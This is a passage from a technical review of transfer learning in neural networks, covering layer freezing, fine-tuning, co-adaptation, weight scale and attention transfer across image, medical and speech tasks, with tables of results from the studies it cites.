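"Co-adaptation" already had another meaning in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had used the word in 2012 for units that are useful only in combination with particular other units. Their remedy, dropout, randomly switches off some of a layer's units at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any fixed combination. Fragile co-adaptation instead concerns successive layers. Each unit in a layer could be useful independently even if the layer as a whole suits only one particular set of layers above it.

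Sato and colleagues point out that the 2014 control lost accuracy even though the network used dropout. But Yosinski and colleagues applied dropout only to the fully connected layers, 6 and 7. The control lost the most accuracy at n = 4 and n = 5, where the last frozen layer was convolutional and had no dropout, and almost recovered at n = 6 and n = 7, where the last frozen layer had dropout.

Dropout may have made layers 6 and 7 easier to build on. If the combination of layer-6 units that layer 7 receives keeps changing, layer 7 can't depend on one exact pattern, and a replacement for it should have less to rediscover. But there are also fewer new layers to train towards the top, and Yosinski and colleagues did not vary dropout, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. It is also disputed how well dropout prevents co-adaptation even within a layer. Sato and colleagues cite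 a 2018 critique by David Helmbold and Philip Long arguing that it doesn't necessarily do so.

The learning rate is another possible cause of the control's drop in accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues describe a single schedule and don't report tuning it separately for networks with frozen layers. The best rate for a partly trained network may be quite different. In Zaidi and colleagues' runs without other regularisation, the best learning rates were on average ten times smaller for methods that re-initialise weights than for standard training. A control with its own tuned schedule might therefore have lost less accuracy.

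AlexNet also lacks batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread over the current batch of images. It often makes deep networks easier to train, so it might help new layers learn on top of frozen ones. Still, an experiment by Eugene Belilovsky and colleagues (described below) shows that training on frozen layers can work well without it.

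### Retraining AlexNet on its own task

The closest later repeat of the control comes from Tamaazousti, Le Borgne and colleagues (2017), in *Learning More Universal Representations for Transfer-Learning*. They trained an AlexNet on 483 ImageNet classes with 569,000 images, close to the size of one half in the 2014 split. They then copied its lower layers, gave the upper layers new random weights and trained the network again on the same classes. They compared freezing the copied layers, fine-tuning them at the same learning rate as the new layers, and fine-tuning them at a tenth of that rate.

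They did not report accuracy on the 483 classes. Instead, they took the activations of layer 7 and trained a linear classifier on them for each of eight other image collections. Their summary score compares each result s with the result r of the original network:

$$\text{score} = \text{median over datasets of } \frac{s - r}{100 - r}$$

The score is a percentage, so +10 means that retraining closed a tenth of the distance to a perfect result on a typical dataset. The table gives the score for all eight datasets and the individual results for four of them. The last column is mean average precision, a measure for images that can have several labels, and the others are accuracies.

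| Copied layers | Score | Caltech-101 | CUB-200 (birds) | Flowers-102 | NUS-WIDE objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 0.0 | 71.1 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Frozen | −11.6 | 64.3 | 29.3 | 41.1 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuned, same rate | −0.1 | 71.5 | 36.4 | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Fine-tuned, a tenth of the rate | +4.5 | 73.9 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

With frozen layers, performance fell on all eight collections, by 2.5 to 9.4 points. When the copied layers could learn at the full rate, the median loss disappeared. BnB and BnB+ showed the same pattern, and Tamaazousti and colleagues likewise attribute it to fragile co-adaptation. The version whose copied layers learned slowest did best on most collections, perhaps because it kept more of what the lower layers had learned while still letting them adjust. But the median doesn't show a large loss on NUS-WIDE, where that version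 did worst.

This is weaker support for co-adaptation than it looks. The 2014 control ruled out specificity by keeping the task the same throughout. Here the network retrains on the same task, but Tamaazousti and colleagues score it on different ones. The new layer 7 in the frozen version may have been just as good at the original 483 classes but less useful for birds and flowers, in which case specificity would explain the loss.

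The cut point makes this plausible. Tamaazousti and colleagues copied six layers in the version whose lower layers trained slowly. If they also copied six in the frozen version, that version corresponds to B6B, which lost almost no accuracy on its own task in the 2014 experiments.

### Freezing and restarting separately

The control both freezes a network's lower layers and reinitializes its upper ones. Later experiments did one without the other, partly on residual networks.

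*SVCCA* and *FreezeOut* both save computation by freezing lower layers during training, while the upper layers keep their weights and continue learning. *SVCCA* (2017) reports that networks settle broadly from the bottom up, and that freezing layers in that order seemed to improve generalisation on CIFAR-10 for both a convolutional and a residual network. *FreezeOut* (2017) tested progressive freezing on Wide ResNets, which are residual networks with more filters per layer, and found higher accuracy than standard training for the same number of epochs. So freezing lower layers need not do harm if the layers above have been learning alongside them.

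Zaidi and colleagues trained over 15,000 models to find out when it helps to re-initialise weights during training. One of their methods divides training into stages. After the first stage, it gives new random weights to everything above the first block of layers. After the second stage, it does the same to everything above the second block, and so on. The lower blocks are never frozen, which makes this closer to BnB+ than to BnB. The method also scales the lower blocks' weights back to their original overall size and inserts a normalisation layer above them. The total number of training steps is the same as in standard training.

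These are their test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, as they added more of the usual aids to generalisation:

| Training set-up | Standard training | With upper layers re-initialised |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 55.5% | 61.0% |
| Data augmentation | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Also a gradually falling learning rate | 71.2% | 74.6% |
| Also weight decay | 77.9% | 77.5% |

With full regularisation, re-initialisation made almost no difference. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, at 87.6% against 83.8% without regularisation and 94.7% against 95.0% with all of it. In these residual networks, new upper layers could therefore replace the old ones with little or no loss of accuracy, provided that the lower layers kept learning. More frequent restarts lowered accuracy in the fully regularised set-up, but each stage then had fewer training steps, so the drop is not necessarily a sign of co-adaptation.

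Together with BnB+, these results suggest that neither freezing nor restarting is enough to cause the loss, and that it takes both. That is what the co-adaptation account predicts, because either the old upper layers are still there or the lower layers can adapt to the new ones. But the evidence comes from different networks and datasets. *SVCCA*, *FreezeOut* and Zaidi and colleagues all used residual networks, and in none of these experiments did the researchers freeze the lower layers and then restart the upper ones. Nor do they cover transformers. They therefore leave open how much accuracy the 2014 control would lose on either architecture. (Setting trained layers back to their starting values without retraining anything, as in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), is a different test, because the remaining layers get no chance to adjust.)

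### Training one layer at a time

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2018) showed that training a network from the bottom up, finishing each layer before adding the next, can work very well. This should be difficult if good upper layers depend on lower layers that learn with them.

The procedure starts with one convolutional layer and a small temporary network on top, called an auxiliary classifier. The two train together to classify the images. The layer is then frozen, and a second layer with its own auxiliary classifier trains on the first layer's output. This repeats up to the top layer, whose auxiliary classifier becomes part of the finished network. In the simplest version, the auxiliary classifier averages the activations over regions of the image and applies a linear classifier. In the other versions, it also has one or two convolutional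 layers of its own.

| Network | Training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, linear auxiliary classifiers | one layer at a time | 58.1% |
| AlexNet | joint | 56.5% |
| VGG-11, auxiliary classifiers with two extra layers | mostly one layer at a time | 67.6% |
| VGG-11 | joint | 67.9% |

The eight-layer network used no batch normalisation. It can be compared only loosely with AlexNet because their designs differ. VGG-11, a plain convolutional network with eleven layers, is a fairer test because Belilovsky and colleagues trained the same architecture both ways, with the same number of epochs per training run. The results differed by 0.3 points. Even this network was not built strictly one layer at a time, since the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers above it were trained together.

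Each stage of this procedure resembles a same-task control, because a layer trains with one set of layers above it, then is frozen while a new set trains on top. Yet accuracy kept rising as Belilovsky and colleagues added layers. In the eight-layer network, top-5 accuracy went from about 23% at the first layer to about 80% at the last.

This shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without joint training of all its layers, but AlexNet's layers may still have been co-adapted. BaseB's layer 4 trained with the four layers above it and could come to rely on all of them. In the layerwise networks, each layer trained with at most two hidden layers and a linear classifier above it (apart from the top of VGG-11), so it had fewer layers to depend on. Good features may be possible without fragile co-adaptation, even if ordinary joint training tends to produce it.

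The depth of the auxiliary classifiers did matter. On CIFAR-10, Belilovsky and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the classes from each layer. With linear auxiliary classifiers, this accuracy rose fastest through the early layers but then levelled off. With deeper ones, it rose more slowly at first but ended higher. So a layer seems to become a better basis for further layers if it trains with a few layers above it, even if those are later discarded. On this evidence, it needs some nonlinear processing above it during training, but not necessarily the exact layers of the final network.

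Sato and colleagues took this further and tried to prevent co-adaptation by never letting the feature extractor train with the same classifier twice. At each step, their method draws a few training images from every class and fits a new classifier to them from random weights. It then adjusts the extractor to lower that classifier's loss on another batch, and discards the classifier. Because each classifier has learned from so few images, it is a weak one, and the extractor has to produce features that work for a whole population of weak classifiers. Formally, the method looks for the extractor weights φ that minimise

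$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,t)} \mathbb{E}_{\theta} \, L\big(C_\theta(F_\phi(x)), t\big)$$

where F is the extractor, C_θ a classifier with weights θ drawn at random from that population, t the correct answer for image x, and N the number of training images. Joint training would instead minimise the loss for a single θ that changes along with φ.

Sato and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with two classes, linear classifiers and a perfect minimum of the loss, every image of a class ends up with exactly the same features. Any reasonable classifier can then separate the classes. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. After this training, they could freeze the extractor, fit a new classifier to a single image per class, and still get high test accuracy. So a change in the training method can make frozen features easy to build on, at least at the boundary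 between an extractor and its classifier. The drop in performance in a same-task control may therefore depend on how the base network was trained as well as on where it was split.

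## Fine-tuned copied layers and the gain that remains

With frozen copied layers, accuracy fell at most cut points. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers learn along with the new ones, the loss disappeared. Networks that started from the other task (AnB+) even did better than baseB, although B had 645,000 training images of its own. These are the average differences in percentage points:

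| Cut points averaged | AnB+ minus baseB | AnB+ minus BnB+ | BnB+ minus baseB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 7 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 to 7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

(The last column is the difference between the other two, so rounding could shift it by about 0.1.)

The fine-tuned same-task control (BnB+) stayed close to baseB's 62.5% accuracy, while AnB+ averaged about 64.1%. Fine-tuning and freezing differed most when the copied layers extended near the top of the network. Accuracy was about 54.5% with seven frozen layers from the other task, but averaged about 64.6% with five to seven fine-tuned ones.

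The gain depends only slightly on how many layers are copied. If these averages weight every cut point equally, copying one or two layers gave a gain of about 1.1 points. This is odd, because those layers hold simple filters that baseB learns well enough by itself. A gain this small would be hard to trust in a single pair of networks, but here it is an average over many.

### Longer training and more data

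Longer training, at least in this two-stage form, does not explain why AnB+ outperforms baseB. The copied layers in AnB+ have trained for 900,000 steps, half of them on each task, while baseB's layers have trained for 450,000. But the copied layers in BnB+ have also trained for 900,000 steps, all on task B. If the extra steps were what helped, BnB+ should gain as much as AnB+, and it gains almost nothing. Yosinski and colleagues did not report a baseB trained for 900,000 steps without interruption, with the learning rate falling half as fast.

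A bigger limitation of the control is that the two networks trained on different images. The copied layers in AnB+ trained on both halves of ImageNet, about 1.29 million photographs from 1,000 classes, and processed each photograph nearly 180 times. Those in BnB+ trained twice on the same half, 645,000 photographs from 500 classes, and processed each one nearly 360 times. More data usually improves a network, so the gain may come from the additional images, the additional classes or both.

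If a network trained on A and B together matched AnB+ when tested only on B's classes, the extra data alone would explain the gain. Yosinski and colleagues did not report such a network. They also published no fine-tuned results for the man-made/natural split, so it is unclear whether a distant task would have helped.

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" suggests that the effects of having seen the base dataset "still linger" after 450,000 steps of fine-tuning. That is plausible, but it doesn't identify what lingers, which could be features or something less interesting about the copied weights.

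### The scale of the weights

Copying weights transfers their scale, or overall size, as well as their features. Scale matters early in training because weights that are too small or too large can make activations and gradients shrink or grow from layer to layer. A network could therefore benefit from the scale of copied weights even if their features were useless for the new task.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in *Transfusion* (2019) on medical images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in about 250,000 photographs of the back of the eye, and five conditions in 223,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing would score 50%.

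With the full set of retinal images, fine-tuning from ImageNet weights helped very little. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, rose from 96.4% to 96.7%, and four smaller convolutional networks gained at most 0.1 points. On the chest X-rays, ResNet-50 did slightly better on two conditions and slightly worse on three, with no difference much above one point.

To isolate scale, Raghu and colleagues took the mean and variance of the ImageNet weights in each layer and drew new random weights from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. This start, which they call "Mean Var", has the scale of the trained weights but none of their features. It clearly sped up training. They also compared final performance on smaller samples of the retinal images:

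| Training images | Random start | Scale only (Mean Var) | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not tested | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, the scale of the ImageNet weights alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that the full weights gave. With 50,000 or more, even the full weights gave hardly any gain.

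The gain also depends on the size of the network. With 5,000 images, ImageNet weights improved ResNet-50 by 2.4 points, but they improved two networks about a third of its size by only 0.1 and 0.3. Raghu and colleagues conclude that copying mostly helps networks that are too large for their data. Still, ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights did better than either small network.

They also copied only the lower part of ResNet-50, gave the rest random weights, fine-tuned everything, and counted the steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first convolutional layer brought the largest single gain in speed, and Gabor filters generated from a formula worked as well as that layer's learned filters. But with 5,000 images, copying only the first layer gave a final AUC of 92.9%, less than a third of the way from the result with random starting weights to the result with the full ImageNet weights.

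Raghu and colleagues looked for reused features by comparing each layer's activations before and after training. The lowest layers changed least, but this alone does not show reuse, because ResNet-50's lowest layer also changed little when it started from random weights. A network this large can apparently learn the task without changing that layer much. Activations stayed clearly closer to their starting point with ImageNet weights than with random ones only in the lowest two stages, so Raghu and colleagues concluded that any meaningful reuse happens there.

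In a further test, they froze the lower layers and found no sign of fragile co-adaptation. Upper layers with new random weights did about as well as upper layers that started from ImageNet weights. They suggest that the upper layers have to change so much for a medical task that they learn to fit the lower layers from either starting point. This doesn't contradict the 2014 control, because the upper layers discarded there were already a good solution to the task, while ImageNet's upper layers were never a good solution for retinal images.

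### Five more medical datasets

Both of Raghu and colleagues' datasets are large and far from ImageNet, where one would expect features to matter least. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, made the same three-way comparison on five datasets, three of them much smaller. They used several networks, including DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Each cell gives the score for a random start, for the mean and variance of the ImageNet weights, and for the full ImageNet weights:

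| Dataset | Images | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | about 25,300 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

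(The scores are AUC except for retinas, where they measure agreement with the correct grades beyond chance, and skin lesions, where they are recall, the share of cases the network finds.)

For ResNet-50 on lymph-node tissue, weight statistics account for almost the whole gain. On skin lesions, the dataset closest to ImageNet by the distance measure that Matsoukas and colleagues used, they account for none of it. In the transformer, they never account for more than about a fifth. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that *Transfusion* had found a special case and that features matter in nearly all the others. (They also copied different numbers of layers, and found that the transformers relied mostly on features in their early layers.)

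The two groups' results differ somewhat even on retinal images. The scale of the pretrained weights accounted for most of ResNet-50's gain in *Transfusion* with 10,000 images, but almost none of it in the study by Matsoukas and colleagues with 3,662. The datasets and scores differ, and Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each kind of start, while Raghu and colleagues used standard settings throughout. Scale may help less when the random start is better tuned.

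The scale of the weights probably doesn't explain the 2014 gain. BnB+ also starts from trained weights, and their scale should be similar to AnB+'s because baseA and baseB were trained the same way on similar photographs. Any benefit from scale should appear in BnB+ too, so the 1.4-point gap between AnB+ and BnB+ more likely comes from something the weights learned from A's images.

### Shuffled images

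Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, removed the features' usefulness by changing the target images instead of the weights. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 images from each of four collections: photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays. The first three contain the same 345 kinds of object. The copied weights improved test performance on all four, most on photographs. Accuracy on clip art was 74.3%, compared with 57.9% from a random start.

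They then cut the photographs, clip art and drawings into square blocks and shuffled the blocks within each image, using smaller and smaller blocks. With blocks of one pixel, no edges or shapes remain, only the collection of pixel values. If copied weights help only because of their visual features, the benefit should disappear as the blocks shrink.

On photographs and clip art, the relative gain in accuracy did shrink, which is good evidence that features had produced much of it. On drawings it did not. Networks with ImageNet weights trained at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while networks with random weights trained much more slowly on small blocks. So copied weights speed up training even when their features can't help.

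Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this remaining benefit to "low-level statistics", meaning the distribution of pixel values. But shuffling the images leaves the scale of the copied weights unchanged, so scale could also explain the benefit.

### One basin for all the copies

Neyshabur and colleagues also give a more concrete idea of how the base task's influence could survive long fine-tuning. They took two networks with weights Θ and Θ̃ and tested a series of mixtures of the two:

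$$\Theta_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde{\Theta}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Mixing the weights of two good networks normally gives a bad one, because the two have solved the task in different ways. Neyshabur and colleagues found this with networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same ones. But when two networks were fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, mixtures in any proportion kept high accuracy, and some did slightly better than either network. The researchers describe such networks as lying in one "basin", a region of weight space where the loss is low throughout and rises outside. Even networks fine-tuned on different image collections, such as clip art and photographs, shared a basin.

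Other measurements support this. After training on clip art, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, while those of two networks trained from random starts were 822 apart. One fine-tuned network was right and the other wrong on 1,203 test images, compared with 1,631 for the pair from random starts. On chest X-rays the difference in distance was much smaller (200 against 255), but the fine-tuned networks still had far more similar features in every layer than the networks from random starts.

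If fine-tuning rarely leaves the basin where it starts, the base task can affect the final network however long the fine-tuning lasts. This would fit part of the 2014 gain at most, because copying only the lowest layers also helped. Neyshabur and colleagues copied everything except the final classifier, which corresponds to n = 7 in AlexNet. At n = 1, seven of the eight layers start from random weights, and the Neyshabur experiments give no reason to think such networks would share a basin.

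To compare layers, they used a measure called module criticality. A module is one layer or one block of a residual network. Take a fine-tuned network, move one module part of the way back towards its weights before fine-tuning, add random noise to it, and leave all the others alone. If θ⁰ and θᶠ are the module's weights before and after fine-tuning, its criticality is

$$\mu = \min_{\alpha,\, \sigma} \; \frac{\alpha^2 \, \lVert \theta^F - \theta^0 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \quad \text{such that the expected loss stays below } \epsilon$$

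where α is the fraction of the change that remains (0 restores the old weights completely) and σ is the amount of noise. Criticality is low if one can undo most of the change and add plenty of noise without harming the network.

Criticality generally increased towards the output. Neyshabur and colleagues see this as agreeing with the 2014 finding that lower layers are more general. The inference is reasonable, because if restoring a layer's ImageNet weights doesn't harm the fine-tuned network, those weights must already have been good enough for the new task. The first convolutional layer is an exception: restoring its ImageNet weights did harm performance on the chest X-rays, even though first-layer filters are the standard example of general features.

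They also fine-tuned from different points in the ImageNet training. Starting from epoch 10 already gave most of the benefit to training speed and to accuracy on drawings. Accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with later starting points, up to about epoch 60. Whatever speeds up training therefore forms early, while the features that help with images similar to ImageNet's take longer.

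### When training from scratch catches up

If copied weights mainly speed up training, a network that starts from random weights should reach the same accuracy given enough time. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár tested this on COCO, a collection of photographs in which networks find objects and draw a box around each. They trained networks for between 180,000 and 540,000 steps. With the longest schedules, detectors trained from random weights caught up with fine-tuned ones. When a box counted as correct only if it closely overlapped the true one, the detectors trained from random weights scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher in two comparisons.

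Training a detector from random weights doesn't seem to require all of COCO's images. According to the survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), it also worked with only 10% of the training data. But finding objects is a different task from naming them, and ImageNet training never requires a network to place a box precisely. The result shows that ImageNet features are replaceable for detection when there are enough labelled boxes, not that they are useless.

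The evidence favours copying layers for classification. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images. Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights beat training from random weights in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset.

However, the gain varied a lot between datasets and was small on two of them. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models to distinguish, their best network reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from random weights. On FGVC Aircraft, which has 100 kinds of aircraft, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. Both datasets have fewer than 10,000 training images, so abundant data can't explain the small gains. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that ImageNet features don't transfer well to such fine distinctions.

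All these comparisons depend on how well each network is trained. Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks generally did better with a small learning rate and randomly initialised ones with a large one, so using one rate for both will favour one of them. Yosinski and colleagues trained AnB+ and baseB with the same schedule. If AlexNet behaves the same way, a lower rate might have increased the gain of AnB+.

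### Memorising random labels

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, went further and studied tasks that don't involve recognition. They trained a network to memorise random labels for the CIFAR-10 images, then trained it to memorise a new set, and measured how much time the first round saved in the second. They measured training speed rather than test accuracy because random labels can't be predicted for new images. The study covers only one small network, with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

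After a warm-up of about five epochs, each epoch spent memorising the first set saved about one epoch on the second. This was still roughly true when the two rounds used different images. Training first on images of pure noise also helped, and for a while each epoch on noise saved more than one epoch on the second set.

To locate the benefit, Yu and Guth reset most of the network to its starting weights before the second round and kept the trained weights in only one kind of layer. Keeping just the last layer preserved much of the saving. But training had made that layer's weights 23.7 times larger overall, and when Yu and Guth scaled them back to their original size, the saving vanished. The last layer had helped only because its larger weights led to larger updates at a fixed learning rate.

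The convolutional layers were different. Their weights had grown by only 14%, and scaling them back changed almost nothing. Yu and Guth therefore looked at their covariance. If W is a layer's weight matrix, with one row for each of its n filters, the covariance is

$$C = \frac{1}{n} W^\top W$$

The covariance C describes which input patterns the filters as a group respond to most strongly, but not what each filter looks like. Yu and Guth built layers that had the trained covariance but took everything else from the starting weights, and these kept some of the saving. Layers with the starting covariance and everything else from the trained weights kept none of it. Covariance explains only part of the saving, however, because its benefit levelled off after about ten epochs of earlier training, while the benefit of the full convolutional weights kept growing.

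This result helps to interpret *Transfusion*. Raghu and colleagues also tried shuffling the ImageNet weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the relations between them. Shuffling worked about as well as matching only the mean and variance, and they suspected that any further gain in speed would have to come from the correlations between weights. Covariance summarizes these correlations, so it captures more than scale but less than individual features. A benefit that scale can't explain therefore isn't necessarily due to individual features.

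In AnB+, the last layer always starts from new random weights, so the growth of its weights can't have contributed to the 2014 gain. The covariance of the convolutional layers could have contributed, but faster training on random labels is weak evidence for higher accuracy on real ones, and BnB+ shows that more training time would have done little for baseB.

### Attention without features

Copied transformer layers normally bring both attention patterns and features, but one can separate the two. The attention pattern determines how much information each image patch takes from every other patch, and the features are that information.

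In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) transferred only the attention patterns of a pre-trained transformer, the teacher. A student transformer with random initial weights either used these patterns directly or learned to imitate them, and had to learn all its features itself. It was about as accurate on the new task as a fine-tuned copy of the teacher, so Li and colleagues concluded that the features learned in pre-training are not essential. The student did worse than the fine-tuned copy when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images.

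That conclusion needs some qualification because the teacher computes its attention patterns from its features. The patterns therefore contain some of the information in those features, such as which patches belong to the same object. The experiment shows that a student can develop good features of its own with this guidance.

Attention transfer also doesn't work for every vision transformer. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 20 teachers from 11 families. The transfer worked for seven families. With the other four, the student did worse than one trained without a teacher, by up to 5.1%. The paper traces these failures to differences in architecture, which can leave a student unable to use the teacher's attention patterns even when it matches them closely.

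Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical, to compare their attention patterns with the teacher's. Students that had learned to imitate the teacher ended up at 0.017 on average. Fine-tuned copies started at zero because they had the teacher's weights, but ended up at 1.65, most of the way to the 2.15 of networks trained without the teacher.

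Ponnock also found that the weakness on unfamiliar images shrank with longer training, falling below a preset threshold in two of three runs. Forcing the students' attention to be more varied had no detectable effect on the weakness. This suggests that the remaining weakness lies in the features, though the evidence comes from a small model and a single teacher.

### Fine-tuned accuracy as a measure of generality

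Fine-tuned accuracy measures how good the copied weights are as a starting point, not how general the features were after training on A. Ponnock's fine-tuned copies show how far a network can move from its copied weights.

Kornblith and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that networks can perform nearly the same after fine-tuning even when some have clearly better features for new tasks than others. They varied four settings used to train a network on ImageNet, including dropout and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty). These changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But when they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its top features, the choice of settings affected performance on 12 new datasets about as much as the choice between their best and worst architectures. After fine-tuning, the settings made only a small difference.

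Fine-tuned accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where features become specific. In the 2014 random splits, the drop in accuracy with frozen layers grew to 8 points at n = 7, while the gain with fine-tuned layers rose slightly as n increased. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned results might conclude that the seventh layer is as general as the first.

A gain after fine-tuning can still be evidence that some features are useful for both tasks, if other explanations have been ruled out. The photographs in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment are a good example, because much of the gain in accuracy disappeared when shuffling destroyed their visual structure. Another is ResNet-50 on skin lesions, where weight statistics without features gave no benefit. The 2014 gain is harder to interpret. BnB+ makes longer training and weight scale unlikely explanations, but AnB+ also learned from twice as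 many images, and no control in the experiment separates the benefit of the extra images from the generality of the features learned from them.

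## Layer-by-layer transfer in later convolutional networks and transformers

AlexNet has only eight layers, so Yosinski and colleagues could test every cut point. Later researchers varied the cut point in deeper networks and in networks for speech and text, but most changed the procedure. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) describes the full procedure as one test with three controls. Many later studies leave out the frozen same-task control, so they can't separate the two causes of lost accuracy.

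Results also depend on how the layers above the cut are initialized. These layers started from random weights in the 2014 experiments, but in several later studies they started as copies of the base network's upper layers, which were already trained to work with the layers below and only had to adjust to the new task.

### An image network cut between blocks

In *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) trained one network per task. They copied every layer except the output layer into a network for another task, froze the first n layers and fine-tuned the rest. Before fine-tuning, they briefly trained the new output layer alone so that its random weights would not send misleading gradients into the copied layers. They then compared the result with a network trained on the second task from the start.

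Fayek and colleagues' image network was a 40-layer DenseNet. Each layer in a DenseNet block receives the concatenated outputs of all earlier layers in that block, whereas a residual network adds a block's input to its output. They cut the network only between blocks, after layers 1, 14, 27 and 39, so they could have missed a drop in accuracy confined to a few neighbouring layers.

Fayek and colleagues moved layers among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of street-level photographs of house numbers. Features learned on either CIFAR dataset transferred with smaller losses than features learned on SVHN. They attribute this difference to the classes, because SVHN's ten digits are a narrower subject than the contents of the CIFAR photographs.

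The amount of data could also explain the asymmetry. They write that such asymmetry can occur between datasets of similar size, but their SVHN training set had 598,388 images and each CIFAR training set only 45,000. When CIFAR features moved to SVHN, the upper layers had 13 times as many images for learning to use them, which alone could make CIFAR features look more general. Limiting SVHN to 45,000 images would have separated the two explanations.

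A same-task control would be of little use in this design. If Fayek and colleagues had copied a network back onto its own task, its upper layers would have started out already trained for that task, so performance would have dropped by almost nothing, however strongly the layers depended on each other. Some of the performance drop on a new task could still come from a failure to retrain the upper layers, and the experiment doesn't measure this.

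### From one language to another

Fayek and colleagues repeated the procedure on recorded speech. The two tasks were recognising the phonemes in a sentence and telling whether the speaker sounded angry, happy, sad or neutral. They used a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a deeper one. In both, performance fell gradually as more layers were frozen, and apart from a few outliers the two curves were similar. They conclude that the tasks influence transfer more than the architecture does. Two convolutional networks are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the results for transformers described below don't fit it well.

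When only the language changes, the curve is less even. *How Transferable Are Features In Convolutional Neural Network Acoustic Models Across Languages?* (2019) adapts the 2014 method to speech recognition in English, Dutch and German, and finds three regions:

- The first two layers transferred completely.
- The layers from there up to the eighth also transferred well, with some signs of specificity to one language.
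- The fully connected layers above them were more specific, though fine-tuning could adapt them to the new language.

A 2018 workshop paper with the same title had found the same regions using only German and English. The abstracts don't mention a same-task control. Such a control would matter most for the middle region, because the specificity there was slight and the 2014 control's accuracy fell most in the middle of the network.

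The researchers then used freeze training, the method from *SVCCA* that freezes layers one after another from the bottom while the rest keep learning. It proved especially useful for transfer. With this method, a copied layer can adjust to the new language before it freezes, which the 2014 procedure doesn't allow.

Eberhard and Zesch (2021), in *Effects of Layer Freezing on Transferring a Speech Recognition System*, give figures for a similar transfer with much less data. They began with DeepSpeech, a six-layer network trained on more than 6,500 hours of English, and trained it on 315 hours of German or 70 hours of Swiss German. Only the output layer got new random weights, because German has letters that English lacks. The table gives the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken:

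| Copied layers | Frozen layers | German | Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 70% | 74% |
| 1 to 5 | none | 63% | 76% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 and 2 | 44% | 67% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 44% | 68% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 | 45% | 68% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 44% | 70% |

In the last row, only the output layer was trained on German, yet the result equals the best in the column. So even the highest hidden layer of a network trained on English was general enough for German. A separate model of German word sequences helped choose the final text in every row, which may hide some differences. Errors on Swiss German rise slightly as more layers are frozen, but differences of one or two points could be chance.

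Fine-tuning all the copied layers (second row) did far worse than freezing them, and on Swiss German it did worse than copying nothing. This is surprising because in the 2014 experiment, fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss that freezing had caused. Freezing just the first layer recovered 15 of the 19 points that separate full fine-tuning from the best German result, so most of the damage seems to come from letting that layer change. Eberhard and Zesch used a single, untuned learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have avoided the problem.

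### Vision transformers on medical images

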